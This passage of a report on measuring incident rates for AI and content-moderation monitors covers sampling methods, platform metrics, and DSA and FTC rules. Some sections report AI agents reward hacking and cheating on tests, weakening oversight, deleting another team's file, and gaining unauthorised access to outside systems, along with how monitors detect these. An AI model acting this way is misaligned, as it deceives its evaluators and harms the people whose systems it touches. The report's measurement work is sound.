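The number of real incidents doubled, but the number of confirmed incidents stayed the same and the detector appears to have become half as precise. A manager might respond by raising the threshold, which would hide more of the incidents. If the vendor trains its next detector on these records, it will also be training it to treat 60 real incidents from the first week, and 160 from the later one, as harmless.

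The records could still give the right answer if reviewers marked which alerts they had read, because 40 confirmed out of 400 read is 10%. This works only if reviewers choose alerts at random. If they read the most alarming alerts first, they will confirm a larger share of those than they would of the rest.

Reading an alert doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. According to the abstract of *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, the employees made correct decisions in 83% of cases but could rarely justify them correctly. Twelve people at one centre are too few to establish a general error rate, and employees who know that researchers are watching may take more care than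 usual.

Still, the 83% shows how much reviewers' mistakes can matter. If reviewers were right 83% of the time about both real and false alerts, and 100 of 1,000 alerts were real, they would confirm 83 of the real alerts and 153 of the false ones. Recorded precision would then be about 24% (236 of 1,000), when the true figure is 10%, and only about 35% of the confirmed alerts would be real incidents. Misjudged alerts therefore make recorded precision too high here, whereas unread alerts made it too low in the earlier example.

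Companies now sell AI systems that triage alerts by deciding which ones a person should review. Software doesn't get tired, so it could read all 1,000 alerts, but customers still need to know its sensitivity and false-positive rate. A drop in the number of alerts that reach people doesn't show that AI triage works, because a system that closed every alert would reduce that number to zero. A fairer test would give the AI system and human analysts the same alarms, as Moosmann and colleagues did with people alone, and compare their decisions with what had happened.

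### Which comparison fits AI incidents?

Common breaches of AI policy resemble spam in having a high base rate. In Securly's data to February 2026, about 20% of student conversations had at least one deflection, a larger share than spam had in two of the TREC mailboxes. Suppose the software catches 90% of breaches. If it never wrongly deflects a permitted conversation, 22.4% of conversations contain a breach, and if it wrongly deflects 2% of them, 20.7% do. The detector's errors hardly change the estimate, but a district can change it greatly by rewriting its policy.

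By contrast, Securly's safety flag rate is only 2%, so false positives could account for few, most or all of those flags. Two figures from the same company's report can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

Serious incidents can be rarer than Axelsson's intrusions. Securly's escalated cases come to about 0.7 per million student activities, compared with his 20 affected records per million. If the escalated cases were the only real incidents, software that wrongly flagged just 1 in 100,000 activities would raise about 14 false flags for every real case. Incidents make up a larger share of whole conversations or days of activity than of single messages, which is one reason for a monitor to assess more than one message at a time.

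The comparison with intrusions can also be too pessimistic. Intruders try to look like ordinary users, whereas a student who wants help may tell a chatbot openly about suicidal thoughts. The comparison is closer for an employee who smuggles out data or an AI agent that an attacker has taken over.

Spam filtering and intrusion detection don't prepare readers for how much people disagree about AI incidents. An email user is usually the best judge of whether a message was unwanted, and can correct the filter with a click. A student often doesn't know that software flagged a prompt, and may have reasons to deny what the prompt meant. A counsellor, a parent and a police officer may each judge it differently. A written policy would have settled much of McHugh's question about probes, but no policy can establish whether a 13-year-old meant a joke as a threat. The precision of the alerts in Lawrence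 depended heavily on what counted as a correct alert, and a better detector would not resolve that.

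## How can the true rate be measured?

A vendor can estimate its true incident rate without reading everything its software scans. Reviewers read a random sample of the flagged units and another of the unflagged ones, and the vendor weights each sample's result by the size of its group, or stratum. The flagged sample provides an estimate of precision, and the unflagged sample provides an upper bound on how many incidents the detector missed.

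The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a unit of analysis and a period, and list every unit that the software scanned.
2. Write a definition of an incident, with examples of borderline cases.
3. Draw units at random from each stratum and mix them, so that reviewers can't tell which ones the software flagged.
4. Have two reviewers label each unit separately, and a third settle their disagreements.
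5. Multiply the share of incidents in each stratum by that stratum's share of all units, add the two results, and publish the total with its margin of error and the reviewers' rate of agreement.

Mixing the samples matters because a reviewer who knows that software flagged an essay may look for a reason to confirm the flag. The definition also needs its own test. According to disinfocode.eu, which publishes platforms' reports on how they handle disinformation, YouTube gives new guidelines to experienced moderators and checks how accurately they can tell forbidden material from permitted material.

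### An example with a 2% flag rate

Suppose a detector flags 2% of prompts, and reviewers find that 100 of 300 randomly chosen flags are real incidents. The detector's precision is one-third, so the real incidents it flags make up about 0.67% of all prompts.

The reviewers also read 300 unflagged prompts and find no incidents, but incidents could still make up almost 1% of all unflagged prompts. If a share *m* of unflagged prompts were incidents, the chance of finding none in *n* random prompts would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5%, just low enough to rule out a share of 1% at the 95% confidence level. In general, when a random sample of *n* prompts contains no incidents, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the share is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three").

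Unflagged prompts are 98% of the total, so even a small share of incidents among them can outweigh everything the detector caught.

| Unflagged prompts read, with no incidents | Upper limit among unflagged prompts | Highest plausible base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.65% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.96% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.77% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.68% |

The last column treats the precision as exactly one-third. With 300 flags, it could plausibly be from 28% to 39%, so the flagged incidents make up between 0.56% and 0.77% of prompts. Missed incidents could add up to 0.1 percentage points, which gives a range of about 0.56% to 0.87%. Reading 30,000 unflagged prompts would barely narrow this range unless reviewers also read more flags.

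If the reviewers instead find three incidents among 3,000 unflagged prompts, the estimated base rate is 0.77%. Based on the same samples, the detector catches about 87% of incidents, but because the reviewers found only three misses, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

The vendor could also have ignored the flags and drawn 3,300 prompts at random from the total. At a base rate of 0.77%, that sample would have included only about 25 incidents, so the margin of error would have been about ±0.3 percentage points, compared with ±0.15 for the two samples.

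### When reviewers make mistakes

Human reviewers face the same base-rate problem as the software. If a reviewer wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts as an incident, then a sample of 3,000 harmless, unflagged prompts will yield about three false incidents. The vendor would conclude that 0.1% of unflagged prompts were incidents its detector had missed, when it had missed none. Every apparent incident is therefore worth reviewing again, which takes little time because there are so few.

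Percent agreement, the usual measure, can also be high when reviewers don't agree on any incidents. Suppose two reviewers each mark three of the 3,000 prompts as incidents, with no prompt marked by both. They still agree on 2,994 prompts, or 99.8%. A vendor should therefore also report how many of the prompts marked by either reviewer were marked by both.

### Reading more of the likely misses

The incidents a detector misses probably cluster just below its threshold. Reviewers can find more of them by reading more of the prompts with high scores, but the vendor then has to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the true rate.

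Suppose that of every 100,000 prompts, the detector flags 2,000. Another 3,000 score just below the threshold and contain 88 missed incidents, while the other 95,000 contain ten. Reviewers who read 3,000 unflagged prompts chosen at random will find about three incidents, but they will find about 29 if they read 1,000 from just below the threshold and 2,000 from the rest. To estimate the total, they count each incident from just below the threshold as three, because they read one in three of those prompts, and each incident from the rest as 47.5. An estimate based on 29 incidents is much steadier than one based on three.

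This method is less useful for showing that the low-scoring text is clean. If all 2,000 low-scoring prompts are harmless, there could still be up to about 140 incidents among the 95,000, by the rule of three. A detector that doesn't recognise a particular slang word for suicide will give low scores to prompts that use it, and reviewers will see few of those prompts if the sampling is by score.

### Correcting an AI judge

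A language model can label far more text than people can, but its labels have errors of their own. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2023, combines a large set of machine labels with a small random set that people have also labelled:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all units + (human rate − judge's rate on the units that both labelled)

For example, an AI judge reads 100,000 conversations and marks 0.9% as incidents. People label 2,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 15 incidents. The judge marked 17 of the same 2,000, including 14 of the 15. It overcounted by two, or 0.1 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 0.8%. The margin of error is about ±0.2 points, half the margin from the 2,000 human labels alone.

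The gain depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Here they disagreed on four conversations. If they had disagreed on 13, the margin would have been about ±0.35 points, barely narrower than without the judge. Unlike a Rogan-Gladen correction that uses error rates from an earlier test, this method measures the judge's errors on the text whose rate the vendor wants to know. It still assumes that the human labels are right.

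Published studies that use AI judges often correct for the judge's errors less fully than this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a language model that looks for cheating in records of AI models taking tests. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how much it missed by running it on cheating that people had found by hand. The institute presents the results as lower bounds, which is reasonable if few false positives remain. But people may find obvious cheating more easily than subtle cheating, so the monitor may miss more than the institute estimated.

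The rates Zhang reported for coding agents have a similar bias. Her team took particular care to avoid false positives in severe cases. A case counted as severe only if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into a live product. In 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, the judge's rate for severe weakening of oversight was 0.0%. If the judge found no cases at all, the rate in similar sessions could still be as high as 0.08% by the rule of three, not counting any cases the judge misses.

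### Platforms that sample what people see

Large video and social media companies have published rates based on random samples for years. Google's *Transparency Report* describes YouTube's "violative view rate", an estimate of the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and adds up their decisions. Because the sample comes from all views, it includes videos that no detector flagged.

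The rate YouTube (2021) first published was 0.16% to 0.18% of views, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. If that range is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, reviewers would have had to judge about 650,000 views. Sampling by score could reduce that number, but estimating a rare event precisely takes a lot of reviewing, even for YouTube.

In the same announcement, YouTube said its automated systems detected 94% of violating content. That is a share of the violations that somebody or something had found, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. The violative view rate is more informative because it includes violations that were still on the site when people watched them. Google's *Transparency Center* lists more than 20.7 million videos removed in the second half of 2025, but that count could rise because of more violations, better detection or more uploads.

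YouTube's rate also depends on its rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a public log of changes to the data, notes that stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 slightly increased the violative view rate. A reader who sees the rate rise that quarter can therefore check whether the definition of a violation changed, which Check Point's readers can't do.

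Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its version "prevalence". It too estimates the share of views that go to violating content by sampling views and having people label them. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 put bullying and harassment at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook. Meta now publishes twice a year, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025. The accounting firm EY audited the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had stated them fairly. Such an audit can confirm that a company followed its own method, but readers still have to decide whether its definition of bullying matches theirs.

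A monitoring vendor could adopt the design with few changes, but views, which suit public videos, are the wrong unit for private chats. Platforms weight content by how many people see it, but a student's message about suicide matters even if nobody else reads it.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI is closer to the monitoring vendors, because its estimates of October 2025 concern private conversations with a chatbot. They cover three kinds of sign:

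| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The second row mixes two definitions. The share of users counts only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts, so their ratio doesn't show how concentrated such messages are. Adding the user shares from the three rows would double-count users who show more than one sign. The share of users with at least one sign is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

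OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are so rare. It explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. But it doesn't publish how many false positives it accepts or give margins of error. For messages with signs of psychosis or mania, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would by itself produce the entire estimate.

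The announcement reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This figure does not support these estimates, because agreement on whether a user is in crisis could be higher or lower. It is also not corrected for chance. Two experts who each called half the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time.

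### Rates from tests

Researchers often choose test cases because they are difficult, so test rates may not match rates from real use, even though their known denominators often make them look more solid.

OpenAI published results from both tests and real use for the same model update. The test columns show how often responses fell short of its guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic. For real use, OpenAI gave only the estimated reduction in such responses.

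| Topic | Test, before | Test, after | Reduction in the test | Reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its models were not yet handling well, so the error rates, including the 9% for conversations about suicide, don't represent average use. Even the relative improvement differed between the test and real use for two of the three topics.

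Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests, in December 2026. It includes a reward hacking rate for each of 20 models, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

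GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs, not 0.8% "of scenarios" as Faisal writes, since one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. The average gives each scenario equal weight, but no employer's work is divided that way. For example, an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A company that used the agent only for work like that one scenario could see cheating in one task out of five, while a company whose work resembled the other 24 might never see any.

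A real task may also offer no opportunity to cheat, or many more than the test did. Instructions affect the rate too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records individually. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. But four of the models cheated more under stricter instructions.

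Kouremetis's figures also show why a test rate needs a stated denominator. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Only 41.5% of runs succeeded, so about 15% of all runs both succeeded and involved cheating. One earlier audit of Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity tasks, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits used different denominators, and may also have used different models, instructions and definitions of cheating.

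Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, a problem that Zhang avoided by studying real sessions. Test rates are better suited to comparing models under identical conditions. A gap as wide as the one between 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is unlikely to be chance, but smaller gaps may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from judging how closely they resemble real work. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

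### What outsiders learn from access

A company that measures its own monitoring can choose which results to publish. An outside review of Anthropic's monitoring shows how much that choice can matter. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI models pursuing goals their developer did not intend, was unlikely, based partly on its monitoring of how its staff use its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, assesses the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one.

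Those examples led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's document and did not draw their own sample of transcripts. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had just announced much wider access for a METR team, similar to an employee's. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first assessment under a separate agreement on disclosure, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,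 though METR could tell readers about the redactions and describe which findings relied on the redacted evidence.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover errors. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search for such transcripts had missed a set, which staff noticed in August while assembling files for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident. A random sample of the 141,000 could not have revealed it, because its transcript was not among them. A vendor's list of scanned prompts can have similar gaps, so an outside reviewer should check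 for them before drawing a sample.

### Obstacles

Random sampling works poorly for very rare events. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of them.

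A targeted search is better in such cases, but it doesn't show how many incidents it missed. Finding all four known incidents again is only modestly reassuring, since a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Vendors could learn more by collecting incidents that came to light in other ways, such as when friends or parents referred a student to a counsellor, and checking how many the software had flagged. If it flagged 30 of 40 such students, its sensitivity for cases like theirs is about 75%. Students whose distress nobody noticed may write differently, so this figure may not apply to them.

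Privacy is harder to overcome. Reading 3,000 unflagged prompts means reading the private messages of students or employees who aren't suspected of anything. Removing names helps, but it can also remove the context needed to tell a joke from a threat, and the text may still identify its writer. Each school could have its own trained staff label a few hundred prompts and send the vendor only the counts. An AI judge would reduce how much people have to read, but a person would still have to read the sample used to correct it. Some families will reasonably object to either arrangement, and if they can opt out, the sample will no longer cover everyone.

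Review time is a weaker excuse, at least for a large vendor. If two reviewers each spend two minutes on each of 3,300 prompts, the work takes 220 hours. A single school could not spare that time, but a vendor with a thousand customers needs to do the review only once to get a general rate. It would need a larger sample to give a separate rate for each region, type of incident or month. Long agent sessions would also take far more than two minutes each to review.

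Reviewers will still disagree about some labels after discussing them, and the vendor can publish these disagreements as a range. Suppose both reviewers call 80 of the 300 flags incidents, and at least one reviewer calls 120 of them incidents. At a 2% flag rate, flagged incidents make up 0.53% of all prompts by the stricter standard and 0.8% by the broader one. A larger sample would make both numbers more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

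## What can regulators require, and what should they ask for?

A vendor with a thousand customers could measure its error rates with a few hundred hours of review, but has little reason to publish them unless a customer or regulator insists. Authorities in Europe and the United States already have some power over error rates, accuracy claims and incident reports, but most of it applies to monitoring vendors only partly or not at all.

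### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that carry or host other people's content, such as social media platforms. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these services to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argued in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is unsuitable when one outcome is much rarer than the other. The Act also did not specify which data to test on or who decides the right answer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires platforms to report precision and recall (also called sensitivity) as well as accuracy,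 and to describe how they calculated them. They must also report a measure of how much violating content people see, and explain any change in counting that affects the figures. Platforms still choose the test items.

The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight large platforms. The last column below, calculated from the other three, gives the share of test items that must have been violations if the platform measured all three figures on the same items.

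| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Below 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Below 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96% | 99.96% | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
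| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

With sensitivity *s* and precision *p*, each violation in the test brings an average of 1 − *s* misses and *s*(1 − *p*)/*p* false flags. Dividing the share of wrong decisions by the sum of these two gives the share of violations:

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − *s* + *s*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

YouTube's automated moderation had an accuracy of 98.9% but caught only 0.15% of violations in user content. If 1.1% of the items were violations, software that never flagged anything would also have scored 98.9%. The 0.15% figure may come from an unusual definition, since YouTube has credited its automated systems with detecting most of the violating content it finds.

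For Snapchat, the formula gives a share of about 145%, so the three figures can't all describe the same items. Snapchat may have combined results from different systems.

Pinterest's figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the items in its test were violations, which can't be true of the site as a whole. If Pinterest measured its 96% precision on that test, precision would drop to roughly 8% where 1% of items are violations. If it measured precision on a random sample of real removals, the 96% could be right. Readers need a description of the sample to tell which it used.

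Platforms must also break the figures down by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube sorted theirs by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues then compared the reports with the DSA's public database of individual moderation decisions. YouTube reported taking about 30 million decisions on its own initiative against user content under its terms of service, but the database contained about 170,000. Outsiders could find this mismatch because the law requires two records of the same activity. A regulator could similarly compare a monitoring vendor's count of alerts with its customers' logs.

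The Commission's announcement, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), promotes the reports as a way to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, explains why volume is not enough. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more of it, or Meta may have caught a larger share or removed more innocent material. Successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests more mistakes, but many people never appeal.

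For the same reason, the success rate of appeals doesn't reveal precision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, 30% of 165 million appeals to platforms led to a reversal. That rate is compatible with 96% precision. If 1,000 removals include 40 mistakes, and users appeal 30 of the mistakes and 70 of the correct removals, 30% of the appeals should succeed.

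Monitoring vendors don't have to publish any of these figures. The Act's reporting duty applies to services that carry or host content, and a company that scans prompts for a school is not moderating a platform of its own. The Act also exempts most small services that would otherwise be covered.

### Accuracy claims in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise deceptively, including those that make accuracy claims without evidence. Two of its recent cases concerned detectors.

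Workado sold a tool for recognising AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while users submitted marketing text. In testing, its accuracy on non-academic text was around 53%.

An official quoted in the FTC press release said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that is fair depends on the denominator. The press release describes the 53% as accuracy on general-purpose content, but the official notice describes it as accuracy on AI-generated text. If the notice is right, 53% is the tool's sensitivity, and a detector that catches half of AI-written text is much better than a coin toss if it rarely flags human writing. Its sensitivity would still be far below the advertised 98%.

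The final order, dated 28 August 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*), bars Workado from claiming that its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. The FTC announced that Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The proposed order required Workado to post a description of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of evidence for AI performance is still developing.

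The other case, from November 2024, concerned Evolv, whose weapons scanners were in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

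The FTC does not say what the 50% is a share of. If half of all students set off a false alarm, a school of 1,000 would have to search 500 innocent students each morning. If half of all alarms were false and the scanners raised 20 a day, the school would have to search ten. The first reading seems more likely, because Commissioner Ferguson (2024) wrote in a *Concurring Statement* that the false alarms greatly reduced the scanner's advantage over ordinary metal detectors.

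Evolv also advertised a report from a "fully independent third party". Ferguson writes that the complaint alleges Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the testers to remove negative findings. According to the FTC's summary, the settlement prohibits Evolv from misrepresenting its detection accuracy, false alarm rates or test results, so Evolv could still publish an accurate false alarm rate. Some news reports, including one by NBC Chicago, instead described a ban on any statement about these subjects.

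These cases apply to monitoring vendors that advertise an accuracy figure. They are less useful against a vendor that advertises only a flag rate, because "our software flagged 1 in 50 conversations" can be true even if every flag was wrong. A vendor that says 1 in 50 students is in danger, or that 1 in 17 prompts carries a serious risk, is making a claim about actual risk, and the FTC could ask for the evidence behind it.

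### Incident reports without a denominator

Other laws require AI companies to report serious events. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires this of providers of high-risk AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance* lists the events covered, including deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and infringements of fundamental rights. One aim is to warn authorities early about harmful patterns, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

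The Commission expected the reporting duty in Article 73 to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The postponement covers Chapter III of the Act, which does not include Article 73. But Chapter III also contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably cover few systems before December 2027.

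In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The deadline is 72 hours in New York and depends on severity in California, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Institute for Law & AI found it far from clear whether a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had triggered any of the three laws. All three states had enacted their laws by July 2026. That month, the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* described a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override them.

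None of these laws produces an incident rate by itself. The number of reports is a product of four quantities:

reports = uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a state receives 10 reports about AI agents in a year with one billion agent sessions, and 20 reports the next year, when there are four billion. If companies noticed and reported the same share of incidents in both years, the incident rate halved even though the number of reports doubled. If they noticed and reported twice the share in the second year, the rate fell to a quarter of what it was. One report can reveal a new danger, so an early-warning system doesn't need a denominator. But a regulator that wants to compare years or companies would also have to collect the number of sessions.

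These laws also do not cover most of what monitoring vendors count. For example, a student's message about self-harm is usually not a failure of the AI system, and an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot is not a critical safety incident.

Matias and Zhang (2026), of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law is too narrow in another way. It identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, which reveal little about what an agent can do once it has tools. They propose criteria based on autonomy, tool use and where a company deploys the agent. They also point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't observe many of the incidents, and they want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

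Monitoring vendors are part of that chain and may see incidents that no developer can, but including them would create new problems. The developer, the customer and the vendor might each report the same event, so a regulator would need to match reports before counting them. Vendors would also be reporting on a danger they sell protection against, and Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also warn that transparency will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents. Their proposals are untested policy arguments, but the point about standards is consistent with what happened under the DSA, where platforms interpreted the same terms differently despite a common template.

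### What to ask a vendor to disclose

A regulator that wanted usable flag rates could ask for eight things.

| Disclosure | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The unit of analysis | Reading a rate per conversation as a rate per prompt, which could overstate Securly's 2% almost tenfold |
| The numerator and denominator, as counts from the same population | Dividing flags from schools with safety alerts by conversations from all schools, which makes the rate too low |
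| The definition of an incident and the threshold for a flag | Treating a choice of cutoff as a fact about users; Check Point's 1 in 35 becomes about 1 in 7 if it includes "potentially sensitive" prompts |
| The detector version | Mistaking a software update for a rise in incidents |
| Precision, with the number of flags reviewed and how the vendor chose them | Counting every flag as an incident, or trusting a tiny sample; one confirmed flag out of three is compatible with a precision of 1% or 90% |
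| Estimated misses, with the number of unflagged units reviewed | Taking a low flag rate as evidence of safety when the detector misses most incidents |
| The number of customers, the largest one's share of units and flags, and the median customer's rate | Presenting one unusual customer as a general pattern |
| Changes since the last report, including in customers and settings | Seeing a trend in figures that measure different things |

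All of this can fit into a short paragraph. A hypothetical vendor might write: "In October, version 4 of our detector flagged 20,000 of 1,000,000 prompts from 300 schools. Reviewers upheld 100 of 300 randomly chosen flags under our published definition, and found three incidents in 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged prompts. The largest school sent 4% of the prompts and produced 6% of the flags, and the median school's flag rate was 1.4%. Our threshold hasn't changed since September, but 20 schools have joined." A reader could then estimate that about 0.76% of prompts were incidents, rather than knowing only that the detector flagged 2%.

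Regulators should ask for both precision and missed incidents, because a vendor can improve one at the expense of the other. Finding missed incidents takes much more reading, so a regulator could phase in that requirement later, as long as it treats the earlier reports as giving only a lower bound on incidents.

### Vendors' objections

Vendors can argue that disclosure helps people evade detection. This justifies keeping keyword lists and exact scoring rules private, but totals reveal much less. Facebook's report shows that its automated moderation misses about 48% of violations, but not which posts get through. Detailed breakdowns are riskier because if a detector catches 90% of threats in English and 20% in another language, anyone who sees both figures can evade it by switching languages. The vendor could publish the total and give the breakdown to an auditor and to schools whose students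 write in that other language.

Error rates don't reveal trade secrets about how a model works, though an exact threshold or a list of training examples might. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise certain AI systems, and the rules on access to its files protect business secrets. An auditor of a monitoring vendor could likewise inspect the detector in confidence and publish only its error rates. The allegations about Evolv's "independent" test suggest that the auditor should draw the sample itself and be free to publish unfavourable results and to state what it had to leave out.

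Some figures could identify a customer. If a vendor monitors only one hospital, the rate it publishes for hospitals is that hospital's rate. The vendor can merge any group with fewer than, say, ten customers into a larger one, and give the largest customer's share as a range, such as 20% to 30%. Readers would still learn that one customer has a large share.

A small company can fairly object to the cost of labelling, and the DSA's exemption for small services is a precedent. But a vendor that can't afford to have people check 300 flags can still sell its software without publishing a national rate, or publish one and state clearly that nobody has checked the flags.

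Companies may also say that borderline cases make error rates misleading. Davy recounts that independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged it in 2019 to publish precision and recall, and that Facebook raised this objection even though it used such measures internally. Facebook's DSA report for late 2025 gives both figures for automated moderation, so there, at least, a legal duty led it to publish what the experts' advice alone had not. Borderline cases are a reason to publish a range instead of a single figure.

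### What a school district can do by contract

Public buyers can track the outcomes of alerts without a new law. A school district sees what happens after each alert, which the vendor often doesn't, and the records from Lawrence show that staff can log it. A useful log needs only four outcomes: a real concern that needed action, a real concern that staff already knew about, a false alarm, and an alert that nobody reviewed. The last category keeps unreviewed alerts from counting as false alarms. The log can leave out the student's name and the text of the message.

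A district can ask for the rest before it signs. The contract could require the vendor to:

- report each month how many prompts or conversations it scanned and how many it flagged;
- announce changes to the detector or its threshold in advance;
- provide the precision and estimated misses across all its customers, with sample sizes;
- allow the district to publish its own error rates;
- let the district leave without a penalty if the error rates are much worse than promised.

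The Evolv case shows why contracts should include a right to cancel from the start. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that one Kentucky district had spent $17 million on the scanners, and the FTC said that Evolv's contracts generally locked customers in for several years. The settlement let certain schools cancel only contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, gave them 60 days to decide, and provided no refunds. One commissioner dissented from this remedy, and Ferguson, who supported it, thought it was at the very edge of the FTC's authority.

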